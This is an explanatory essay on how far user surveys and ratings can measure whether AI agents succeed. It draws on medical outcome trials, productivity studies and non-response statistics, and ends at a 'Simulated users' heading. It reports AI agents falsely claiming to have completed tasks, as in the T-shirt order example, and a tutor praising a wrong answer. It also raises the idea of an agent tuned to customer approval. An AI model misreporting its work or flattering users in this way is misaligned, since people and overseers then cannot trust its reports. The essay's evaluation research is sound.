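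The figure of 10 is an illustration, though it matches a common rule of thumb that an important change is about half a standard deviation. A review of 38 health studies found that most estimates were close to that size. de Vet and colleagues argue that half a standard deviation is nearer to the smallest change people can perceive than to the smallest they consider important. The threshold can also depend on where people start. In studies of back pain, patients with more severe disability needed a larger improvement before they considered it important. The shop would do better to ask its own customers how large a change matters to them than to use a threshold from elsewhere.

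### Acting on the answers

The best-known evidence that collecting such reports can help people is a trial that Ethan Basch and colleagues ran at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. *Remote Oncology Care* describes how they randomly assigned 766 patients receiving chemotherapy for advanced solid tumours to usual care or to an online reporting system. Each week, an email prompted patients in the online group to report on 12 common side effects. The system emailed a nurse if a symptom was severe or had become markedly worse, and doctors received summaries at the patients' visits.

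Quality of life improved for 34% of patients in the reporting group and 18% in usual care. Emergency department visits were less common with reporting (34% of patients, compared with 41% in usual care). Median survival, published in 2017, was 31.2 months with reporting and 26.0 months without.

The gain must have come from what people did with the reports, since a questionnaire can't relieve nausea. Basch, Charlot and Dueck (2020), in *Population‐level evidence of survival benefits of patient‐reported outcome symptom monitoring software systems*, note that care teams miss up to half of patients' symptoms. The alerts gave nurses a chance to treat problems they might not have known about. But the trial compared the whole system with usual care, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the alerts, the doctors' summaries, or patients paying closer attention to their own symptoms.

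Later results on survival are mixed. *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer* reports one other trial in which patients lived about 7 months longer with electronic reporting, and another that found no significant difference but was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit. The PRO-TECT trial, which Basch also led, tested weekly reporting among 1,191 patients with metastatic cancer at 52 US community practices. Patients in the reporting group had better physical function, symptom control and quality of life, but the final results, published in 2025, showed no significant difference in survival. The evidence is therefore stronger that electronic reporting improves how patients feel than that it extends their lives.

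The shop's equivalent of the nurse's alert is a rule that sends every "no" on question 1 and every "yes" on question 4 to a member of staff. When the customer with the missing $60 replies a week after the chat, someone can ask for her new card details and send the money again. The shop should keep her original "no" as the agent's result, because a "yes" given after staff fixed the problem would reflect their work.

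## Knowing what users cannot judge

Sending every "no" to a member of staff helps only the customers who know that something went wrong. Suppose a customer paid $60 for a coat and $5 for delivery, and the shop's policy is to refund both, but the agent refunds only the $60. She sees the money in her account, doesn't remember the delivery charge, and answers that her problem is completely solved. She understood the question and answered honestly, but the shop still owes her $5.

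Users can report honestly and still be wrong. They can't see some results, and they can't judge others without a comparison they don't have. They may judge an agent's manner instead of its work. They also forget, and their standards change. Rewording the question fixes few of these problems, so the shop has to know which answers it can rely on.

### Satisfied raters and failed tasks

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon released in September, measured how often pleasant conversations with customer-service agents hid failed tasks. It used a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. Mostly automatic checks then establish whether the agent made the right changes in the database and gave the customer the required information. The researchers tested 25 agents, built from models by six companies, and collected about 3,700 transcripts.

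Three people also rated 150 transcripts for satisfaction on a seven-point scale, without knowing which tasks had succeeded. Their average rating was at least 5 for 40 of the conversations, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%). It had failed at nearly the same rate across all 150 (86, or 57.3%), so a high satisfaction rating did not help predict whether the task had succeeded.

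The 57.5% comes from only 40 satisfying conversations, so it has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 conversations is stronger evidence. It was slightly negative (−0.147), and even a modest positive correlation would probably have shown up in a sample of that size. The panel also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return, and none of these predicted success. The three raters agreed closely with one another, so careless rating doesn't explain the result.

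In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a small purple shirt. The agent reported that it had made both changes, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, but one order was unchanged, which a reader could not have known from the visible chat. In another test, the researchers cut conversations off after six steps. That version of the agent completed none of its tasks, yet the panel gave it 4.64 on average, higher than it gave any of the three versions in the best tier, which completed 63% to 68% of their tasks.

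The researchers also had language models rate the 25 agents' conversations. One played an ordinary shopper and saw only the chat. Another played a supervisor and also saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls.

| Rater | Failed, among conversations rated satisfying | Failed, among all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel, visible chat only | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model as shopper, visible chat only | 32.7% | 40.2% |
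| Model as supervisor, with goal and tool calls | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The supervisor did much better, and Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to the evidence it had. That is plausible, but the supervisor also had different instructions, which were to judge whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task. Even with access to the log, it wrongly gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7.

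Averaging over many conversations doesn't make satisfaction a reliable measure of success. One version of the model Qwen3-32B completed 37% of its tasks and one version of DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 75%, but the simulated shopper rated them almost equally, at 5.60 and 5.53. The supervisor's scores ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates (a correlation of 0.94). But when two agents' success rates were within 10 percentage points, the scores ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart.

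Checking that a conversation ended normally was not a reliable way to detect failures. The check worked well for the agents that the researchers had deliberately cut short, but 96.5% of the 1,485 failures among the 25 agents occurred in conversations that ended normally.

These results are about satisfaction, not what customers would report about their own outcomes. The panel read other people's conversations, in which the customers were simulated. Raters were instructed to judge how it felt to be served, and were warned that an agent can feel great to deal with without solving the problem. A real customer who was sent the wrong T-shirt would find out when the parcel arrived and could report it in a survey a week or two later. The 150 transcripts also seem to come from 12 versions of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of them deliberately impaired, so 57% is not an estimate of how often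 current agents fail.

Bodhwani and colleagues also examine a smaller set of conversations with mathematics tutors that people had rated for satisfaction. Of these conversations, 31 were rated at least 8 out of 10, and the answer was wrong in 12 of those 31 (38.7%). The researchers don't give the error rate for conversations with lower ratings, so we can't tell whether the ratings were related to correctness. But one example shows how a learner can miss an error. Eleven players each pass to every other player three times, and the question is how many passes they make in total. The tutor worked out that each player makes 30 passes, then announced a total of 165 and said "Well done!" The correct total is 330, but the conversation was rated 10 out of 10.

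### Patients and clinicians rating the same conversation

A randomised study published in October compared real users' impressions with expert judgment. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, assigned users of Google's health app to one of two kinds of AI help before a doctor's appointment. One was an agent that, in a fixed order, asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary. The other was a chatbot on the same model with minimal instructions. The analysis covered 802 adults and 866 conversations. Users filled in a survey straight after 460 of the conversations, and clinicians who didn't know the study's design reviewed 272.

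| Share rating 4 or 5 out of 5 | Structured agent | Basic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients: prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patients: satisfied with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Clinicians: comprehensive at every step | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Clinicians: medically safe at every step | 93.7% | 96.4% |

Both groups preferred the structured agent except on safety, where the difference could easily be due to chance. But patients' survey answers correlated only weakly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, with nearly all correlations between −0.3 and 0.3. Tan and colleagues conclude that patient satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality.

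The conclusion is reasonable, but the test behind it was lenient. The researchers tested whether any correlation was greater than 0.3, so failing to find one doesn't show that the true correlations were zero. Only one clinician reviewed each conversation, which adds noise. Most clinical ratings were also high (every summary received full marks for safety, for example), so there was little variation for patients' answers to correlate with.

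Patients and clinicians could agree about which agent was better without agreeing about which conversations were better. Suppose half the conversations used each agent, and the only link between satisfaction and comprehensiveness was that the structured agent scored higher on both. The gaps in the table, 12 and about 17 percentage points, would produce a correlation of only about 0.02 across individual conversations. A shop could therefore find that ratings are nearly useless for identifying bad conversations but still rise when it switches to a better agent. The results from Amazon suggest that shops shouldn't count on ratings to rise in this way.

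The clinicians also did not measure whether the appointments went better. The researchers asked about that 14 days later but received only 95 replies, 59 of them from people who had seen a doctor. Among those 59, 78% of those who had used the structured agent and 69% of those who had used the chatbot felt that the visit matched what the AI had led them to expect, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

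### Time saved, compared with what

A user can say how long a task took with an agent, but she can only estimate how much time the agent saved, because she didn't observe how long the task would have taken without it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) is the best-known demonstration that users can misjudge whether AI saves them time. In this trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

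The programmers logged the task times themselves, so their mistake was in judging how long the tasks would have taken without AI. On average, a task that would have taken 60 minutes without AI took about 71 minutes with it. To believe that AI had saved 20%, a programmer would have to think the same task would have taken 89 minutes without it. The programmers had also logged times for work without AI, but on different tasks, so they couldn't compare the two directly. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were no more accurate, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

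The slowdown result is now out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and agents have improved greatly since then. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning programmers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

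METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the real savings were probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed the tasks on which AI would help most. Participants had already begun holding back tasks in the first trial, according to one participant's post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. Task times had also become harder to measure, because programmers worked on something else while an agent ran.

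METR is therefore changing the design. It is considering running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, giving programmers fixed tasks, and assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI. The last option would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. The follow-up can't show whether programmers have become better at judging how much time AI saves them.

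METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project. Seven people gave at least two estimates of ten times the value or more. METR could examine the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

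### What the Copilot evaluations measured

The British government has evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel, in several trials. Most of the evidence on time saved comes from users' own estimates. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, is the most useful here because the department also watched people work. The department issued 1,000 licences for three months in late 2024 and analysed 300 diaries, in which staff recorded how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. Overall, 72% of the staff were satisfied.

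Evaluators then observed 11 people, some with Copilot and some without, and marked their work without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Hours saved per task, from diaries | Observed time, with and without Copilot | Accuracy out of 5, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 0.6 | 25:01 and 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Slides | 0 | 10:47 and 18:30 | 1.5 and 5.0 |
| Summarising | 0.8 | 12:37 and 41:34 | 4.0 and 2.5 |
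| Emails | 0.2 | 7:30 and 7:43 | 4.3 and 4.0 |

The diaries and observations agree on summarising but conflict on data analysis, where staff reported saving time but the observed users were slower and less accurate. With so few people, one unusually skilled analyst could have produced that result. The observations give reason to doubt the diary figure but aren't good enough to replace it.

The diary figures also depend heavily on what counts as a saving. Staff initially seemed to save 1.5 hours each time they generated images, but they often didn't use the images, or made them only because they had Copilot. When the Department for Business and Trade counted time spent on such tasks as a loss, the 1.5-hour saving became a half-hour loss. Staff could report accurately whether they had used an output and whether they would normally have done the task, and these answers improved the estimate.

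Respondents were less able to report errors. When asked whether they had encountered false or misleading information from Copilot, 43% said no and 22% said yes. The department notes that it can't tell whether some people failed to spot the errors.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 staff who had no licence. After adjusting for job, grade and attitudes to AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. However, staff reported all the figures themselves, and the licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, so users may have differed from the others in ways the adjustment missed. An earlier trial across government, in which users reported saving 26 minutes a day, had no comparison group.

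The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, which reports that earlier trial, also found that 82% of users wouldn't want to go back to working without Copilot. This is good evidence that they liked having it, since only they could say whether they did. For the 26 minutes, timing their work would have been more reliable than asking them.

### Whether people noticed a weaker negotiator

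Anthropic used an office marketplace to test whether people can tell when a weaker agent has represented them. The $27 difference on the broken bike was an extreme case, but across all the sales, Anthropic estimated that the stronger model got sellers $2.68 more for the same item and saved buyers $2.45. The median price was $12. People with the stronger model also completed about two more deals.

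Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, but the scale measured balance between the two people, not whether either could have done better. A more direct test came from the 28 people who had the stronger model in one market and the weaker model in another. They ranked the results of every market without knowing which model had represented them. Seventeen preferred the stronger model's results, and 11 preferred the weaker model's.

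Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. That may be right, but 17 out of 28 would also be expected if about 60% of people could tell, and a sample this small is compatible with anything from 42% to about 77%. People may also have preferred the weaker model's results for good reasons, such as getting an item they wanted more. The safer conclusion is that an average loss of a few dollars was hard to see even with the results side by side.

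### Memory and changing standards

Users can also misremember things they once knew. In a 1996 study, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman had patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, then asked them afterward how painful the whole procedure had been. The later ratings mostly reflected the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes. The length of the procedure made little difference, even though it ranged from 4 minutes to over an hour. Similarly, a customer who spends an hour chasing a refund and then has a friendly six-minute chat may remember the experience as better than it was. Asking users soon after the experience, and asking how many calls or minutes it took, reduces this problem.

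People's standards can change even when their memory is good. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz set out a model of this in 1999, calling it response shift. They were trying to explain why patients with serious illnesses often report a quality of life close to that of healthy people. They described three kinds of change, each of which could affect the shop's customers:

- Recalibration is a change in what the points on the scale mean. A customer who once thought a reply within two days was quick may find an hour slow after a few months with an agent.
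- Reprioritisation is a change in what matters most. Once replies are instant, she may care more about whether the agent understands her.
- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the idea itself includes. She may come to think that "solving my problem" includes preventing the next one.

Researchers sometimes estimate recalibration with a "then-test", which asks people after treatment to rate their earlier state again by their current standards. Suppose a customer rates the ease of resolving problems with the shop at 60 out of 100 before the shop starts using the agent and at 65 afterwards, a gain of 5 points. When asked afterwards to rate the earlier service again, she gives it 45. The gain is 20 points by her current standards, which have risen by 15 points. The method's weakness is its reliance on memory. She may have forgotten what the old service was like, or may assume it was worse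 because the new one is supposed to be an improvement.

A comparison group helps only partly. If the shop randomly keeps some customers on the old service, outside changes, such as other shops introducing faster agents, will affect both groups. But the new agent may raise the standards of the customers who use it. Their ratings could then fall below those of the other group even though they get more problems solved in less time. A change in standards doesn't affect the number of times a customer had to contact the shop.

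Response shift can reflect a real change. A patient who adapts to a disability and enjoys life more is reporting a real improvement, and a doctor who "corrected" her answer would discard it. Similarly, a shop should want to know if a customer now cares more about being understood, but it shouldn't treat her lower score as evidence that fewer refunds arrived.

### Whether satisfied patients do better

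*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012), which critics of satisfaction surveys in medicine often cite, used a national survey of about 52,000 US adults. The survey asked how often doctors had listened, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time, and how people rated their care overall. Compared with the least satisfied quarter of patients, the most satisfied quarter had somewhat lower odds of visiting an emergency department, but 12% higher odds of a hospital stay and about 9% higher health spending. Among the roughly 36,000 people with mortality data, the most satisfied quarter also had a 26% higher risk of dying (confidence interval 5% to 53%) over an average of about four years.

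One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to drugs, tests and procedures they don't need. An agent that gives customers whatever answer they want could do similar harm, particularly if its developer trained it on customers' approval. But the study didn't examine whether the extra treatment was unnecessary or whether it caused any of the deaths.

The main criticism is that sicker people see their doctors more often, and may grow closer to them and value them more. Illness would then cause both the satisfaction and the deaths. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic diseases and for how healthy people said they were, and the association became stronger when they left out the sickest patients. This weakens the criticism but doesn't rule it out, because a survey records only part of how ill somebody is. Another weakness is that people rated a year of care from all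 their doctors, and some died years later, after care they had never rated.

Other studies point the opposite way. Seth Glickman and colleagues (2010) found that, among 25 US hospitals, those with more satisfied heart-attack patients followed treatment guidelines more closely and had lower death rates, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. William Boulding and colleagues (2011) found that hospitals with higher satisfaction had fewer patients return within 30 days. Cathal Doyle and colleagues (2013) reviewed 55 studies and found that better patient experience usually went with safer and more effective care. Almost all of this evidence is observational too, so good management might account for both happier patients and better results.

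John Chang and colleagues (2006) compared 236 vulnerable older patients' ratings of their care with their medical records and found no link between the ratings and the technical quality of the care. Ratings were higher, though, among patients whose doctors communicated better.

The studies probably disagree partly because they compared different things. Chang and Fenton compared individuals, whose ratings depend on their expectations and temperament as well as their care, while Glickman and Boulding compared hospitals, where many of those personal differences average out. The survey questions also matter. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Matthew Manary and colleagues argued that surveys reflect quality best when they ask about a particular episode of care, soon afterwards, and focus on the patient's dealings with staff. Patients are best able to report whether a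 nurse explained which warning signs to watch for at home, and that explanation can prevent a return to hospital.

Fenton's result is therefore a poor reason to stop asking patients about their care, but it does undermine the assumption that a satisfied patient must have received good treatment. Assuming the same about satisfied customers would be just as unsafe.

### What to ask and what to look up

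The shop can sort its questions by who could have known the answer. If a customer's account conflicts with a record, someone should investigate before overruling either. For example, when a customer says her refund is missing, the ledger may show a payment that went to somebody else's card.

Ask users:

- what they wanted, and whether what they got suits them
- whether a problem they can see for themselves, such as a broken login, has gone away
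- how often they had to contact anyone again, and how much time they spent
- whether specific things happened, such as the agent telling them when to expect the money
- whether they have noticed any new problem
- how they felt about the service

Take from records, tests or expert review:

- whether the amount, date, recipient and order details were correct
- whether the agent did everything it claimed to have done
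- whether it checked the customer's identity and kept her data private
- whether its advice, calculations or code were right
- how long the chat lasted, and how many calls or messages reached the shop

Find out by comparing similar users or tasks with and without the agent, or with a different one:

- how much time the agent saved
- whether another agent would have got a better price
- whether users ended up better off than they would have been otherwise

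## Getting answers from enough users

Most customers won't answer the shop's survey. If those who reply have had better or worse results than those who don't, the survey will give the wrong figure even if every answer is true. Statisticians call this non-response bias.

### Who doesn't answer

Customers leave surveys unanswered for very different reasons. One gave up on her refund and now deletes the shop's emails unread. Another got his refund on time and has nothing to say. A third asked for help with a hacked account but never got the survey, because the agent had changed the email address on file to the hacker's.

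Some people never knew that an agent had acted on their behalf. Suppose the shop's agent also cancels orders that look fraudulent, and it cancels one customer's order by mistake. A survey of people who chatted with the agent would leave her out if she never did. To include her, the shop has to draw its sample from a log of everything the agent did. The survey can then ask her whether her order arrived, since she can't rate an agent she has never heard of.

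The harm from missing answers depends on why they are missing. If a faulty mail server loses every fifth survey, the lost surveys are effectively a random selection, so the estimate is less precise but not biased. If regular customers reply more often than new ones, the shop can correct for that because it knows which customers are which. Statisticians call the missing answers in this second case "missing at random", which confusingly means random among people who share the same known characteristics.

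Missing answers are harder to deal with when the outcome itself affects who replies. Customers with unsolved problems may reply less often than similar customers whose problems were solved, or more often if they are angry. The shop can't tell which is happening from the replies alone, because it doesn't know how things turned out for the customers who didn't reply.

### The range behind an 80% result

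Suppose the shop picks 2,000 of the month's 10,000 conversations at random and emails those customers a week later. It gets 400 answers, and 320 of them say the problem is completely solved. That is 80%, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The margin accounts only for chance variation and assumes the 400 who answered are typical of the 2,000.

Without that assumption, the survey shows much less. If none of the 1,600 silent customers had their problem solved, the true figure is 320 out of 2,000, or 16%. If all of them did, it is 1,920 out of 2,000, or 96%. Economists call such limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who developed them. If a share r of customers answer and a share p of those say "solved", the true rate lies between

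r × p and r × p + (1 − r)

The width of the range is 1 − r, the share who didn't answer, or 80 points here. A larger survey wouldn't narrow it. If the shop emailed all 10,000 customers and the same share replied, it would have 2,000 answers and a smaller margin of error, but the range would still run from 16% to 96%.

It would do better to pursue a few of the silent customers. Suppose it picks 200 of the 1,600 at random and phones them, asking only whether the problem is solved. Staff reach 140, and 70 say yes. The result for all 2,000 now depends on what the shop assumes about the 60 it couldn't reach:

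| Assumption about the 60 | Solved among the 200 | Solved among the 1,600 | Solved among all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None solved | 70 (35%) | 560 | 880 (44%) |
| Same as the 140 reached | 100 (50%) | 800 | 1,120 (56%) |
| All solved | 130 (65%) | 1,040 | 1,360 (68%) |

The last column adds the 320 customers who had already said yes. The best estimate falls from 80% to 56%, and the range narrows from 80 points to 24. Because the 200 are a sample, chance could move either end of the range by about 5 points, so a cautious report would give a range of 39% to 73%. These figures depend on choosing the 200 at random. If staff called the customers who seemed easiest to reach, the results couldn't represent the other 1,400.

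The follow-up also shows that the headline figure was wrong because customers whose problem was solved were more likely to answer the email. If 1,120 customers had their problem solved and 320 of them answered, their response rate was 29%. Of the 880 whose problem was not completely solved, 80 answered, or 9%. The shop should repeat the calls regularly, and after any big change to the agent, rather than just subtract 24 points from next month's figure, because the response rates can change. An outage, for example, could make unhappy customers much more likely to reply.

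### When weighting helps

Weighting gives more influence to respondents from groups that seldom answer. Suppose half of the 2,000 customers wanted to track an order and half wanted a refund:

| | Customers | Answers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking an order | 1,000 | 300 | 270 (90%) |
| Refund | 1,000 | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 | 320 (80%) |

People with the easy request were three times as likely to answer. To correct for this, the shop counts each tracking customer who answered as 3.3 people and each refund customer who answered as 10. The weighted result is 70%, halfway between 90% and 50%.

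That is better, but still 14 points above the estimate from the phone calls. Weighting works only if the refund customers who answered had the same results as those who didn't. If people whose refunds failed were less likely to reply, weighting by type of request can't correct for that.

Weighting works best when the shop knows something about every customer that is closely correlated with the outcome. For example, it could use a phone log to identify customers who called again. The shop can check the ledger for refunds to customers who didn't answer, and call them only about results that leave no record.

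### England's falling response

England's programme for hip and knee replacements shows how hard it is to keep patients answering questions for years. Hospitals must take part, but patients can refuse.

The response rate for the NHS's hip and knee replacement questionnaires depends on what one counts. According to NHS Digital, then the health service's data agency, hospitals collected first questionnaires equal to 85.7% of hip replacements in 2018/19, and patients returned 71.0% of the second questionnaires they were sent. But only 49.5% of operations had both questionnaires linked to the hospital's record. Some of the loss was clerical, since about a fifth of the first questionnaires couldn't be matched to an eligible operation. The 49.5% figure is the most relevant to measuring improvement, which requires both questionnaires and a record of the operation. For knee replacements in 2021/22,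 NHS Digital could link both questionnaires for 17,049 of 74,082 operations, or 23%.

The number of second questionnaires has fallen sharply, even though hospitals now perform more operations:

| Year | Hip operations | Second questionnaires | Knee operations | Second questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 78,000 | 51,000 (65%) | 83,000 | 59,000 (71%) |
| 2015/16 | 77,000 | 50,000 (65%) | 84,000 | 59,000 (70%) |
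| 2023/24 | 78,000 | 21,000 (27%) | 96,000 | 25,000 (26%) |
| 2024/25 | 90,000 | 30,000 (33%) | 116,000 | 35,000 (30%) |

NHS England's *Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs) in England, Final 2023/24 data* suggests that the pandemic and cuts to its own resources may have contributed to the fall. If so, part of the fall was unrelated to how patients felt and would be less likely to bias the results. But NHS England released the 2024/25 figures as management information instead of an official statistic, partly because so few people had responded.

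Of the hip patients who answered in 2024/25, 85.8% felt much better. With answers from only a third of patients, the formula used for the shop's survey gives a range of 29% to 95% for the share among everyone who had the operation. A figure near 29% is unlikely for an operation with such a good record, but even a modest difference in outcomes between patients who answered and those who didn't could hide a real gap of a few points between two hospitals or create a false one.

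Some patients are also more likely to drop out than others. In the programme's early years, men, younger patients, non-white patients and people from poorer areas were less likely to return the second questionnaire. Weighting can correct for those differences if the hospital has recorded them, but not for patients who don't reply because their operation went badly.

The programme also seems to have done little to improve care at first. Varagunam and colleagues (2014) found little evidence that hospitals' performance improved over its first three years. The study couldn't settle whether the questionnaires had an effect, because the programme began everywhere at once and left no hospitals for comparison. Still, the result is plausible, because hospitals in England got scores based on questionnaires that patients filled in about six months after surgery, whereas in the cancer trial at Memorial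 Sloan Kettering, a nurse received an alert while the patient still felt ill.

### Medicare's 50% rule

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has set a minimum response rate for a similar measure. Its webinar for hospitals, *July 2025 Public Reporting HSRs* (2025), explains the measure. Patients aged 65 or older report their pain and physical function before a hip or knee replacement and again 300 to 425 days afterwards. A hip patient's score has to rise by 22 points to count as a substantial improvement, and a knee patient's by 20.

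Hospitals must submit complete answers from both dates for at least half of their eligible patients. The webinar gives the example of a hospital with six such patients. Four complete the first questionnaire and four complete the second, so each questionnaire has a response rate of 67%. But only three patients complete both, so the hospital's overall rate is 50%, just enough to pass.

Starting in fiscal 2028, a hospital that doesn't submit enough data loses a quarter of its annual payment update, regardless of how well its patients recover. HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), from an association of health-care finance managers, puts the equivalent penalty for 2027 at 0.8 percentage points.

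The first voluntary results covered operations from January to June 2023. More than 100 hospitals took part in some way, but only 42 submitted even one complete pair of questionnaires for an eligible patient. Among hospitals with enough data for a score, response rates ranged from 5% to 100%, and over half reached the 50% threshold. The scores estimate the share of patients who improved substantially, and they ranged from 47% to 82%, with an average of 69%.

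CMS adjusts the scores for differences between patients and gives more weight to answers from the kinds of patient who are less likely to respond. It treats patients who refuse like any other non-responders because the form has no code for refusal (CMS, 2023). The weighting is the same kind as in the shop's example and has the same limitation. Setting the adjustments aside, if half of a hospital's patients answer and 69% of those improved, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%, which is a wider range than the gap between the best and worst hospitals.

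Long forms also led to missing data. In the first round, 47% of the records from before surgery lacked at least one item that CMS needed to adjust the scores, such as back pain or how well the patient understood medical information, while only 30% lacked the questionnaire about the joint. In the second round, the figures fell to about 40% and 20%, so hospitals seem to improve with practice.

Little of this data is public yet. CMS postponed the release of hospitals' response rates in its *July 2026 Hospital Quality Public Reporting Data Refresh* (2026), issued in August. It had planned to publish the first mandatory results, for operations between July 2024 and June 2025, in the summer of 2027.

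### Choosing how to ask

CMS lets hospitals collect answers on paper, online or by phone, either themselves or through an outside company. The shop has a similar choice:

| Channel | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the chat | Cheap, and the customer is already there | Comes before she knows whether the refund arrived, and misses people who left early |
| By email | Cheap, and the shop can wait until the outcome is known | Easy to ignore, and may not reach people who are locked out of their accounts |
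| By phone | Can reach people who ignored the email | Expensive, and customers may say yes to be polite |
| Independent collector | Neither the shop nor the agent's vendor chooses whom to pursue | Costs more, and customers' details leave the shop |

A sensible plan for most shops is to email everyone in the sample and phone a random selection of those who don't answer. Having someone independent collect the answers is more worthwhile when money depends on the result.

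Mixing phone and email answers can also skew the results, because people may be more polite on the phone. Some of the 70 who told a caller that their problem was solved might have answered no by email. The shop could test this by phoning 50 customers who had already answered by email and comparing each customer's two answers.

Asking too often makes people stop answering. The shop can limit this by surveying only a sample, asking each person at most once every few months, and leaving out anything it can look up, such as the order number. It can also explain what the answers are for. Patients told CMS they were more willing to complete the questionnaire if they knew it would help other patients like them.

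Some customers won't want to take part. The shop shouldn't phone anyone who has asked it not to, but it should still count them in the 2,000. Removing them would raise the reported response rate without adding any answers. Privacy also affects what the message can say. If a couple shares an email address, a message that mentions the coat could spoil a present, and one from a pharmacy could reveal something more serious. It is safer to use "Your recent chat with us" as the subject line and put the details behind a login.

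The survey should be in the language the customer used in the chat, and someone who speaks that language should test the questions. Otherwise the customers the agent understood least may also be the least likely to answer, and the survey would overstate how well the agent does.

Sometimes someone answers for the customer. A daughter who manages her father's orders may know more about the refund than he does, but she can't say how much the delay worried him. CMS requires hospitals to record who completed each questionnaire. The shop should do the same, and allow for the possibility that a customer's AI assistant filled in the form.

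### Feedback buttons and predicted satisfaction

Many AI products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but few people use them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who regularly used the company's internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of their conversations. If the shop's customers gave ratings at the same rate, the shop would have ratings from 200 of its 10,000 conversations, and the range of possible results would be 98 percentage points wide.

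*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, reports that 75.7% of the ratings in one set were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. According to the paper, such figures shouldn't be compared with general use because the users who give ratings are self-selected, but trends in the ratings are informative. However, a trend could also mislead if a redesigned rating button attracts different users.

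Alternatively, a model can predict satisfaction from what users type. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of each message that followed one of the assistant's replies. It found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as the feedback buttons did, and agreed with human labels in 75% of a checked sample. Developers who sent more negative messages were slightly less likely to return in the following weeks (a correlation of 0.15).

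This method still couldn't score the one-third of conversations in which the developer wrote only one message, and those may include the people who gave up immediately. It also measures mood, so it would have counted the customer with the $60 coat as satisfied because they thanked the agent.

A language model can also judge the agent's answer without feedback from the user. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that this loses information. They had models revise replies that users had complained about in real conversations, both with and without the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%.

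The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model to judge which revision was better. It chose the right one in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge could also declare a tie, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that it did worse than a coin toss. Automated and human verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed also agreed poorly for real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). Answers that the researchers had deliberately broken give stronger evidence, because the verdicts agreed far more closely (a kappa of 0.81). For these, the judge chose correctly 54.6% of the time for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller one.

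A prediction can still help the shop decide whom to phone. Suppose a model flags 400 of the 1,600 silent customers as probably unhappy. Staff could phone 100 of those and 100 of the other 1,200, then count each flagged customer they phoned as 4 people and each of the others they phoned as 12. This makes the estimate more precise if the model is good at spotting unsolved problems. The estimate stays unbiased even with a poor model, as long as staff reach the people they call, because it is based on what customers said.

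### Simulated users

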